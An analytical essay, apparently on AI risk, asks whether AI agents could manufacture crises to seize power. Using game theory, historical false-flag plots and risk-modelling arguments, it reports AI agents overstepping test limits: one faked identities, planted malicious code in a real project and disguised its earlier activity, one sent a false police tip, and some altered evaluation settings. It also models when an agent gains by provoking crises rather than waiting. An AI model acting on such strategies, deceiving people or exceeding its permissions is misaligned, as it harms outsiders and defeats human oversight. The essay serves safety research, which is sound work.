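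The leaders of two countries, A and B, each choose a hawkish action, such as mobilising troops, or a dovish one, such as negotiating. Being hawkish costs a leader *c*, and only that leader knows how large the cost is. A hawkish leader gains *μ* if the other is dovish, and a dovish leader loses *d* if the other is hawkish. If *p* is the chance that the other leader will be hawkish, the advantage of being hawkish oneself is

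*μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*p*.

Suppose *d* is larger than *μ*, so that leaders fear being caught unprepared more than they value catching the other side unprepared. The advantage of being hawkish then increases with *p*, and each leader is more hawkish when they expect the other to be. Economists call such actions *strategic complements*. Leaders whose cost is below *μ* are always hawkish, and those whose cost is above *d* are always dovish. Those in between are waverers, whose choice depends on what they expect the other leader to do.

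The model also includes an extremist in country A who wants A's leader to be hawkish and B's leader to be dovish, and everyone knows this. The extremist knows how averse A's leader is to aggression, but B's leader doesn't. The extremist's only possible action is a public gesture.

1. A provocation makes B's leader more hawkish, which the extremist dislikes. It is worth making only if it will turn A's leader from dovish to hawkish, so the extremist keeps quiet if A's leader would ignore it.
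2. B's leader understands this, and infers from a provocation that A's leader is about to become hawkish. B's leader therefore becomes hawkish as well, unless the cost is too high under any circumstances.
3. A's leader expects this and becomes hawkish in self-defence, so B's leader turns out to have been right.

The extremist does some damage even by staying silent. B's leader can infer from the silence that A's leader isn't one of the waverers the extremist could have pushed. Those waverers would otherwise have been peaceful, so B's leader becomes slightly more suspicious. Both leaders would be better off if the extremist didn't exist.

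The model also gives some idea of how much control the extremist has. Suppose, for illustration, that *μ* is 2, *d* is 4, and each leader's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 6. Without the extremist, leaders are hawkish if their cost is 3 or less, which is half the time. After a provocation, the chance that B's leader is hawkish rises to two-thirds. If A's leader has a cost of 3.2, being hawkish is now better by 2 − 3.2 + 2 × ⅔, or about 0.13, so this leader switches from peaceful to hawkish. But a provocation is worth making only if the cost to A's leader is between about 3.02 and 3.33, which happens about one time in twenty. The extremist's presence reduces the chance that both leaders are peaceful from 25 per cent to about 22 per cent. In this example, the extremist can sway a leader who was already close to being hawkish but has little influence over others.

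Fromkin advised governments to refuse to react to provocation. A leader who does this alone may be unprepared for a hawkish opponent. The two leaders could agree to ignore the provocation, but each would urge the other to be peaceful whatever they planned to do themselves, so neither would learn much from the other's promises. A leader who does nothing may also look weak to voters.

All this depends on actions being strategic complements. If *μ* is larger than *d*, leaders are more inclined to back down when they expect the other side to be hawkish, as in a game of chicken. A gesture that made B's leader more hawkish would then make A's leader more dovish, so the extremist would have no reason to make it. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2016) uses a different model of bargaining and finds that leaders behave this way if conflict is very costly or there is little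 advantage in moving first. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons during their 2001 crisis, although this result would seem to make nuclear powers hard to provoke.

An extremist who doesn't know what A's leader is thinking has less control. If relations are already tense, a provocation may still be worth the risk. If relations are calm, a provocation may make B's leader hawkish while A's leader stays peaceful, which is the worst result for the extremist.

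### Emergencies and the people who declare them

A crisis is often useful to a leader because it brings emergency powers. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy normally had a 5 per cent chance of eroding in a given year, for example, the chance would be about 8 per cent in a year of emergency. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), a later version of the paper, explains that emergency powers let a leader bypass democratic constraints while appearing to respect the constitution.

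The correlation between states of emergency and democratic decline doesn't show that ambitious leaders create emergencies to gain power. The same legal declaration can follow a real earthquake, an exaggerated riot or an invented plot, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between them. A leader who already intended to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as part of that plan, in which case the decline of democracy would explain the emergency. An economic collapse could also cause both riots and support for a strongman. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse.

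Researchers would have to investigate the events behind each declaration to find out who caused the emergencies. They might still fail, as historians of the Reichstag fire have.

A leader who can declare an emergency has less need to cause a crisis, because a small disturbance may be enough and the leader decides whether it counts as an emergency. The leader always has this option, though it looks like good luck. If the power grid's scheduler could decide when emergency rules applied, it could treat an ordinary gale as an emergency.

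Emergency powers may not be the main way a crisis harms a democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, argues that little solid theory or evidence supports claims that terrorism destroys democracies. It considers emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state and the rise of populist politics as ways this could happen, and tentatively favours the last two. Both can outlast the crisis, so an agent that missed the original opening might still benefit years later.

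### The plots nobody knows about

All of this evidence comes from records, which can be misleading when a crisis was manufactured. An undetected false flag would be recorded as an attack by the people blamed for it. Carter's data attribute 75 per cent of attacks to a group, usually because the group claimed responsibility or because its methods were familiar. Someone who staged an attack in a group's name could fake the claim and copy the methods. If many such plots succeeded undetected, people have had more control over crises than the evidence suggests.

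Other plots leave no record because the plotters gave up. They may have failed to find accomplices, lost their nerve, or staged a provocation too weak for anyone to notice. If there were many such plots, people have had less control over crises than the evidence suggests.

The two gaps could greatly distort the known success rate. Suppose 30 of 100 plots succeeded. If historians found out about 15 of the successes but only 10 of the failures, they would think 60 per cent of plots succeed. If the successful plotters hid their work better, and historians found out about 6 successes and 35 failures, they would think only about 15 per cent do. Without knowing how many plots are missing from each group, historians cannot tell even whether the known success rate is too high or too low.

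Statistical studies have the same problem. To learn when groups choose not to attack, Carter had to add 6,073 unobserved decisions to the data. Carter assumed that if an active group didn't attack in a given year, it had decided not to. For almost every country, a group counted as active only after its first attack, so the data leave out groups that gave up before then. Other ways of adding the missing decisions gave similar results, but none of them could account for plots that nobody had recorded.

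### Which human limits would an AI share?

Human plotters need accomplices who are willing, competent and discreet, and each new accomplice increases the risk of a leak. Rumours of the Mukden plot reached Tokyo before the explosion. An AI might be able to use copies of itself, which it wouldn't have to recruit or pay and which might share its aims. This would remove one of the most common reasons plots fail. But the copies would run on computers that somebody owns, and they may leave logs that a private conversation between officers would not. They may also make the same mistakes, so a method that catches one could catch the rest.

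People also work slowly and can attend to only a few things at once. An extremist organisation might spend years on a single rivalry, while an AI might be able to watch twenty and act on whichever one had a wavering leader. If each rivalry had an independent one-in-twenty chance of having such a leader, as in the example above, the chance that at least one did would be about 64 per cent. The AI would have no more influence over any particular leader than a human extremist would, but it would have more leaders to choose from. This helps only if almost any crisis would suit its purpose.

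An AI could also be better informed. The extremist in Baliga and Sjöström's model knows what A's leader is thinking, but real extremists often have to guess, and may provoke the wrong leader at the wrong time. An AI that handled a government's correspondence might not have to guess. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs on both sides are trusted advisers, which would be an even greater advantage. The extremist in the model can influence the leaders' estimates of *p* only through a public gesture whose purpose everyone understands. An adviser could privately tell each leader that the other was preparing for war, and neither would know that the adviser wanted war.

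Fear of losses might also deter an AI less than it deters human groups. The groups in Carter's study became much less willing to provoke governments when they expected to lose more than a few members. An AI that could replace its copies might not mind losing most of them, though it would still have reason to fear a response that reached every copy.

Other people's choices would limit an AI much as they limit people. Even the most skilful provocation fails if the rival backs down, or if the government makes a few careful arrests and carries on as before. A more persuasive AI could presumably change more minds, but several of the conditions that made governments react in these studies, such as weak institutions or a right-wing cabinet, would be hard for a provoker to change quickly. An AI that wanted a reaction might have to look for a target already likely to react.

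The aftermath would also be hard to control. Years of fighting in the Donbas killed more than 14,000 people without either side gaining ground. An AI could respond to surprises faster than a human plotter, unless the crisis had cut its power or led frightened managers to disconnect it.

Exposure might do more damage to an AI than to human plotters. Egypt could put the Israeli agents it caught in 1954 on trial, but other intelligence services could go on planning similar operations. If people discovered that an AI had staged an attack, they could withdraw every copy of it they still controlled, and they would probably become more suspicious of other AIs too.

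## What have AI systems done so far that resembles making an opening?

No AI system is known to have manufactured a public crisis on its own initiative. The evidence so far covers parts of the process. To make and use an opening, an agent would have to notice that its circumstances were blocking it, try to change them, deceive people, provoke a useful reaction, and exploit that reaction.

By late 2026, AI agents had done the first two of these without anyone asking them to, and had attempted the third. In experiments, models could also change people's opinions when researchers told them to. People using AI image generators had set off some of the reactions that an agent would need. But these were all separate cases. In the case that came closest to combining them, the person the AI was trying to deceive refused to cooperate.

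### The maintainer who refused

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack by having them break into simulated company networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. The testers had left the internet connected, partly so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Seven models made 122 attempts at a challenge, and the 19 actions occurred in 10 of those attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

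According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), in the most serious case Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data, but its instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. After the permitted methods failed, it noticed that a machine on the test network sometimes contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It decided to put malicious code into a project there, expecting the machine to download it. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

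Mythos 5 needed the approval of the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. It submitted the code and emailed the maintainers, pretending to be human. An outside developer opened some of its other code in a secure environment and warned the maintainers that the code was malicious. Mythos 5 then created another false identity to vouch for the change. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused, and Mythos 5 was still pressing for approval when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

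This was a very small-scale attempt to make an opening. A maintainer would normally reject suspicious code from a stranger, and the invented supporter was meant to get the maintainer to accept it. Mythos 5 faked support rather than danger, so this wasn't a manufactured crisis. But like the plots of 1931 and 1954, it depended on how someone else reacted.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model use this kind of social engineering on real people. UK AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, and says that a nearly impossible task may push a model towards breaking the rules. But the task's difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because in some attempts agents acted this way even though they had the instructions they needed to succeed as intended.

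One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found these and used them. This is a minor real example of Carlsmith's point that one AI's attempt can become another's opportunity, although the later agents inherited resources they could use rather than a crisis.

Separately, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had altered evaluation settings in July 2026.

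### Invented pressure in the XZ affair

People had pressured a maintainer in much the same way a few years earlier. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work on it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022, other accounts began complaining on the project's mailing list that updates were too slow and urging Collin to let somebody else help run it. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby.

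Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version containing a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it the next month after noticing that some logins took about half a second too long. The new version had not yet reached most Linux users.

The accounts that complained had almost no other presence online, so many investigators think they were part of the same operation. Nobody has publicly established who ran it.

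Jia Tan gained control of the project, whereas Mythos 5 couldn't get even one change accepted. One likely reason is that Jia Tan had done many months of useful work and so had some standing when the complaints began. The complaints also made an existing problem worse, since Collin was already short of time. Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions all took place within four days, and it had no reputation to draw on. This may be due more to the test than to the model, because an agent with a limited budget and one task to finish has little reason to spend two years earning trust. An agent whose regular job was maintaining software would earn that trust through its ordinary work.

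### Replaying the attack

Both AISI and Anthropic later replayed the incident without real internet access, to find out what would have made Mythos 5 stop.

A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited one of these summaries at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

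With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Anthropic's results seem more encouraging in one respect. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points in the task, but in only 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. In replays that started partway through the attack, however, the model stopped by itself only 2 per cent of the time, or 5 per cent if the transcript made clear that it was dealing with real developers.

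The two sets of results are consistent if timing matters. A warning worked fairly well before the model had committed to the attack and hardly at all afterwards. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, quotes Anthropic's explanation, a kind of "momentum" in which the model's notes and past actions imply to it that somebody has approved its approach.

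Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that "motivated reasoning" led Mythos 5 to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. Its clearly invalid arguments all favoured that conclusion. For instance, it argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers use one. It also became more likely to reach that conclusion as the task went on, without any new evidence for it. But the researchers lack the information about its training needed to confirm the cause.

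It is hard to know whether Mythos 5 sincerely took the maintainer for a character in the test. If it did, the incident shows carelessness more than a willingness to deceive real people. Its answers to direct questions count against this excuse but don't rule it out, because a model may not consider the same things during a long task as it does when asked a question. For someone trying to prevent a manufactured crisis, the distinction might not matter much, since an agent that wrongly thought it was in a simulation could do the same damage.

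#### Other models, other scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack an outsider to reach its goal. They counted how often each of eight models went as far as trying to deliver malicious code, and looked at the reasons the models gave when they held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
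| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried, mostly because it expected to fail. That is not very reassuring, because a more capable model, or the same model with better access, would face fewer obstacles. OpenAI's next two models in the table tried more often. The researchers think growing capability may partly explain both this increase and the one from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. These increases are some of the most direct evidence available that greater capability can make an AI more likely to try to make its own opening.

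It isn't strong evidence, though. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its attempts that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. The rate also fell sharply in Anthropic's later models, from 60 per cent in Mythos 5 to almost nothing in Mythos 5.1. Better training may explain the drop, but the later models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of its attempts. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion.

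### What persuasion experiments measure

Mythos 5 failed to persuade one wary maintainer, but models have done better with members of the public who agreed to talk to them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, published in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The experiments covered 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

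A conversation with a chatbot changed people's views by 40 to 50 per cent more than reading a short message written by the same model. Combining the methods that worked best produced an average shift of about 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. Specialised training and instructions to use plenty of facts increased persuasion much more than tailoring the argument to the individual. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and about 30 per cent of the factual claims in the most persuasive set-up were wrong.

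Views about election candidates seem harder to change, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters about 10 points.

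These are large effects for political persuasion, but they don't easily translate into an ability to cause disorder. Participants had volunteered to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot, with nobody else arguing the other side. In the British experiments, only about 40 per cent of the effect remained a month later. The researchers also measured opinions rather than actions, and a shift from 40 to 56 in someone's view on banning fireworks does not make them noticeably more likely to riot.

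However, the average shift may understate the danger, because a crisis can start without the average person acting. A riot can start with a few hundred people who were already angry. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a provoker needs only one leader who is close to changing course. Experiments on the general public provide little information about such people.

They also test something different from what most manufactured crises require. The commander at Mukden needed to believe, for one night, that Chinese troops were attacking, which didn't require a new opinion about China. A false report of an event can succeed without changing anybody's values, if it reaches someone whose job is to respond. It would be more useful to measure how often officials act on a convincing false report before checking it.

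#### Many accounts at once

An agent running many accounts could make a false report look as if it came from independent witnesses. University of Zurich researchers tried a version of this on real people without telling them. Between late 2024 and early 2025, AI accounts posted well over a thousand comments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Some accounts used invented personal histories, and one claimed to be a trauma counsellor. The forum's users were furious when they found out, and the researchers agreed not to publish the results. The experiment is good evidence that AI accounts can take part in a forum for months without most of its users noticing.

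In that case, people decided the accounts' purpose. To study how much direction such accounts need from each other, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a simulated social network and gave some of its AI users a shared campaign to promote. When these users were told who their teammates were, they coordinated almost as much as when they could hold planning discussions. The agents repeated one another's messages and converged on the same themes.

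Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI swarms could maintain lasting identities, adapt to people's replies and create a false impression of public agreement. This is a forecast of what people could do with the technology, and it doesn't show that a swarm has caused unrest. The simulated social network contained no people, so it can't show whether people would have believed the campaign. The agents in AISI's test found and used each other's accounts on the real internet without instructions to do so, but they recruited no human supporters.

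### Alarms that people made with AI

Cases where people used AI to spread false alarms are the best available evidence of how society reacts to a fabricated emergency, whether a person or an AI fabricates it.

In an early example, on the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts with paid verification badges spread a picture, probably AI-generated, that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon. One of the accounts looked as though it belonged to the news company Bloomberg. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3 per cent. Within about half an hour of the picture spreading, the local fire department denied that there had been an explosion, and shares recovered within minutes.

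The market reaction was small, and later events suggest the picture may not have been essential. On 7 April 2025, a false headline said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. American shares gained more than $2 trillion within minutes, then lost most of it once the White House denied the report. The swing required only a claim that investors badly wanted to be true, and no AI.

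#### A bridge in Lancaster

On the night of 3 December 2025, a small earthquake shook north-west England. A picture then appeared online that seemed to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, learned of it at about 12:30 a.m. and stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge. The bridge was undamaged, and the line fully reopened at about 2 a.m. The hoax delayed 32 trains. A BBC journalist put the picture through an AI chatbot, which pointed out places where it might have been manipulated.

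Network Rail was right to stop the trains, because a ninety-minute delay does far less harm than a train on a broken bridge, but this also made its reaction easy to predict. European governments responded with force to only a small share of the terrorist attacks that Carter studied, whereas a railway that hears of a damaged bridge will almost always stop its trains. AI Impacts objects that nobody can predict a long chain of human reactions, but this objection is weak when only one reaction is needed and that reaction is standard procedure.

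The earthquake also helped whoever made the picture, because it made a false emergency believable. On an ordinary night, staff might have wondered why a bridge had suddenly collapsed. An AI agent that watched for real accidents and added false reports to them would likewise need less skill than one that invented a crisis from nothing.

#### Officials who received false messages

Later that December, President Macron of France said that an African leader had contacted him in alarm about a video on Facebook. The AI-generated video showed what looked like a news reporter announcing a coup in Paris. French officials asked Facebook to remove it, but the company at first replied that the video didn't break its rules. The video had more than ten million views before it disappeared, and the correction took days. Anyone in Paris could see that there was no coup, so the video fooled people mainly at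 a distance, and it didn't lead any government to act.

Fake private messages can take longer to expose than public ones because fewer people see them. In mid-June 2025, somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. The impersonator contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The State Department warned its diplomats in a message dated 3 July, more than two weeks after the approaches began. American officials said the attempts had failed and weren't very sophisticated.

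This sort of opening can last only until someone corrects the false alarm. Half an hour would have been too short for most of the human plotters in the historical cases. Even the Mukden officers, who had troops waiting, needed a night. Half an hour may be plenty for software. An AI agent that caused a false alarm to get an emergency permission could use the permission within seconds, before anyone had inspected the bridge. But the agent would have to be ready beforehand, and somebody would need the authority to grant the permission that quickly. There is no evidence that anyone used the confusion in these AI cases to do something else. The cases show that people react to AI-made alarms, but not that the reactions give an agent the particular opening it needs.

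### Would anyone know?

The closest known case of an AI making a false report to the authorities by itself was so minor that they didn't notice it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending information to the police, and the model filled it in. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes its message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms.

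The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later. The tip doesn't seem to have been an attempt to get anything from the police, so it was a false report but not a manufactured crisis. The case shows that a model can invent evidence for a real emergency service without anyone asking it to lie. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

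Companies are searching for more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. A smaller search in July had missed one of the four because it left out some transcripts that turned out to involve internet access.

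This is reasonably good evidence that Anthropic's models were not often attacking outsiders during its own tests. It is much weaker evidence about systems that other people run. AISI's incident took place on its own computers, and its staff found out because the security team noticed unusual data leaving the network. By then, the agent had already contacted real people. If somebody ran a freely available model on a private computer, there might be no record to search.

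A large crisis is harder to hide than a small false report. A false tip can sit unread among spam for months, but a blackout or a military clash would bring investigators, and an AI that caused one would have to leave very little evidence or make someone else look responsible. AI systems have therefore probably made more small false reports than anyone has counted, but it is much less likely that an AI secretly caused one of the large public crises of recent years.

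## How does a risk estimate change if openings can be made?

Nobody knows how often an AI would succeed if it tried to create a crisis, but a simple model can show how much a risk estimate depends on that success rate. The numbers in the model are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

### Waiting for an opening or trying to make one

Suppose an AI agent can do something harmful only during a large crisis. External crises of the right kind happen at random at a rate *L* of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years on average. If events happen at random at a rate *r*, the chance that none happens in *t* years is exp(−*rt*). For an agent that only waits, the chance of at least one opening in five years is therefore

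1 − exp(−5*L*) = 1 − exp(−0.25) ≈ 22%.

Now suppose that the agent also tries to make openings, once every two years on average, and that each try succeeds with probability *q*. It makes openings at a rate of 0.5*q* a year, so the total rate of openings is

*R* = *L* + 0.5*q*.

A weak agent might have a *q* of 0.02, so one try in fifty succeeds. Its total rate of openings is 0.06 a year, giving it a 26 per cent chance of an opening in five years. An assessor who treated all openings as external would estimate 22 per cent, which is only slightly too low.

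For a strong agent with a *q* of 0.4, the total rate is 0.25 a year and the chance is 71 per cent. Only a fifth of this agent's openings come from outside, so the history of wars and disasters is of little use for predicting when it will get one. Made openings become as common as external ones when *q* reaches 0.1.

These are chances of getting an opening, and the agent might still fail to use it. The record of human plots is missing too many plots to determine *q*.

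The model also treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, which is probably wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of criminals trying to get phishing emails past an AI detector. They learn from a hundred failures how to design the next attempt, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually gets through. But defenders learn too, so *q* could rise or fall over the five years.

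### When failed tries give the agent away

People may notice a failed try and shut the agent down. Suppose that half of all failed tries end the agent's chances in this way. The agent fails 0.5(1 − *q*) times a year, so exposure happens at a rate of

*D* = 0.25(1 − *q*).

The agent now gets an opening only if one comes before exposure. The chance of that within five years is

*R*/(*R* + *D*) × [1 − exp(−5(*R* + *D*))].

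The part in square brackets is the chance that an opening or an exposure happens within five years. The fraction in front is the chance that the opening comes first.

This gives the weak agent a 15 per cent chance, so it would do better to wait, which gives it a 22 per cent chance. If it tries to make an opening, it is about four times as likely to be exposed as to succeed. The strong agent's chance falls from 71 to 54 per cent, but that is still far higher than if it waits. The results for other rates of exposure are below.

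| Share of failed tries that end the agent's chances | Only waits | Tries, *q* = 0.02 | Tries, *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% | 71% |
| A tenth | 22% | 23% | 67% |
| Half | 22% | 15% | 54% |
| All | 22% | 10% | 43% |

Trying beats waiting once *q* is above about 0.08 if half of failed tries end the agent's chances, or above 0.16 if all of them do. Catching failed tries therefore gives weak agents, but not strong ones, a good reason not to try. Even if every failure ended its chances, the strong agent would be nearly twice as likely to succeed by trying as by waiting.

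If people catch only a tenth of failures, even the weak agent gains slightly from trying. People could easily miss that many when the attempts are small. The Philadelphia police, for example, didn't notice the false tip that an AI sent them.

The table assumes that waiting is safe, but an agent that waits may not last five years, because developers replace their models. Suppose this one would be replaced at a random time, after five years on average, whatever it did. Waiting then gives it only a 14 per cent chance, and trying becomes worthwhile once *q* is above about 0.06 rather than 0.08. An agent that expects to be replaced soon has less to lose from a risky attempt.

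### Why multiplying averages goes wrong

An assessor usually won't know how good an agent is at making openings. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.4, and only the strong agent could do serious harm with an opening. Ignoring exposure, the chance that the agent is dangerous and also gets an opening within five years is

½ × 71% ≈ 36%.

Another assessor separately estimates a 50 per cent chance that the agent is dangerous and about a 49 per cent chance of an opening, averaged over the two possible agents. Both estimates are correct, but multiplying them gives 24 per cent, which leaves out about a third of the risk. The result is too low because the dangerous agent is also the one that gets more openings.

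A third assessor looks up how often wars and disasters happen, and multiplies 50 per cent by 22 per cent to get 11 per cent, which is less than a third of the true figure. Exposure lowers all the chances but doesn't remove the error. If half of failed tries end the agent's chances, the true figure is 27 per cent, while multiplying the averages gives 17 per cent.

In general, if *C* is the agent being capable enough to be dangerous and *O* is an opening occurring,

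P(*C* and *O*) = P(*C*) × P(*O*) + Cov(*C*, *O*).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if dangerous agents get more openings than harmless ones and zero if they get the same number. It could be negative if people guarded the most capable agents so closely that those agents got fewer openings than weak ones. Multiplying the averages would then overstate the risk.

The assessor can easily avoid the error in this example by working out the answer for each possible agent before taking the average. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does something similar for cyberattacks that people carry out with AI. It multiplies the chances of success at each step of an attack, but makes those chances depend on how well the AI scores on tests of hacking ability. A high score raises several of these chances together, which accounts for some of the correlation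 between steps.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models of AI risk simply assume their parameters are independent, and that this is "rarely justified". For instance, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. One reason for the assumption is that it saves work. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has forty-five.

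A common remedy is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which factors influence which others. But Jackson and colleagues note that a standard network can't contain loops. An AI might create a loop by making an opening, using it to get a new permission, and then using the permission to make a larger opening. To represent this, a modeller would need a separate copy of each factor for each period and would have to estimate many more numbers.

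#### Imagining that the earlier steps have happened

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is valid if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith, for example, multiplies conditional probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), but warns that the method can introduce its own biases. It is also hard to estimate the probability of a step while fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

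The main mistake in what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy" is failing to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 per cent chance and multiplied them to get about 2 per cent. After Trump had passed the first four, the same method still gave him only 25 per cent, but prediction markets gave him 74. Yudkowsky thinks that Silver was probably imagining the later stages as they looked in 2015. If Trump had passed four stages, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed.

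Yudkowsky also objects that people often overlook other routes to the same outcome, and that they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. He recommends against this style of reasoning altogether.

Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he wanted more evidence about how the method performs in practice before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems a fair request, since Yudkowsky gives only two examples and Kaufman's estimate is one of them.

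The same mistake with AI would be to estimate the chance of a war in today's world rather than in a world that already contained an AI capable of taking over.

Years without an opening should also change the estimate. If the agent in the model has been trying to create an opening for five years and none has occurred, the chance that it is the strong one falls from 50 per cent to about 28 per cent. But if a strong agent would have waited until the sixth year to start, those five years are no evidence that the agent is weak.

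### Terrorism and the formula for risk

Analysts of terrorism have argued about these problems for longer. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government set up the Department of Homeland Security, which adopted methods that engineers had developed to study accidents in nuclear reactors. One of its main formulas was

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the American emergency-management agency, describes multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence as a widely used way to estimate risk. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does.

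Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations between its factors. Two years later, Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended this kind of analysis, arguing that expected losses are a useful first indicator of the risk from terrorism. They said that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, and that there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems in this respect. On this view, an analyst can assign a probability to a terrorist's actions just as an engineer can assign one to a valve sticking.

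Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists differ fundamentally from valves because they look for weaknesses, choose when to act and may find out what the defender expects.

#### The patient attacker

One of their examples is an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is at least *p*. Suppose the chance of success on any given day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If *p* is 50 per cent, the attacker acts on the second day on average and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If *p* is 90 per cent, the attacker waits until the tenth day on average and succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

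The target is equally well defended in both cases, but its "vulnerability" is 75 per cent against one attacker and 95 per cent against the other. Brown and Cox therefore call a risk estimate that doesn't specify *p* "underdetermined".

This attacker can only wait for good days, so a high success rate requires a long wait. An attacker who could create good days might succeed often without waiting long. Vulnerability would then depend on the attacker's patience and its skill at creating openings, neither of which is in the formula.

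#### Attackers who learn more than the defender

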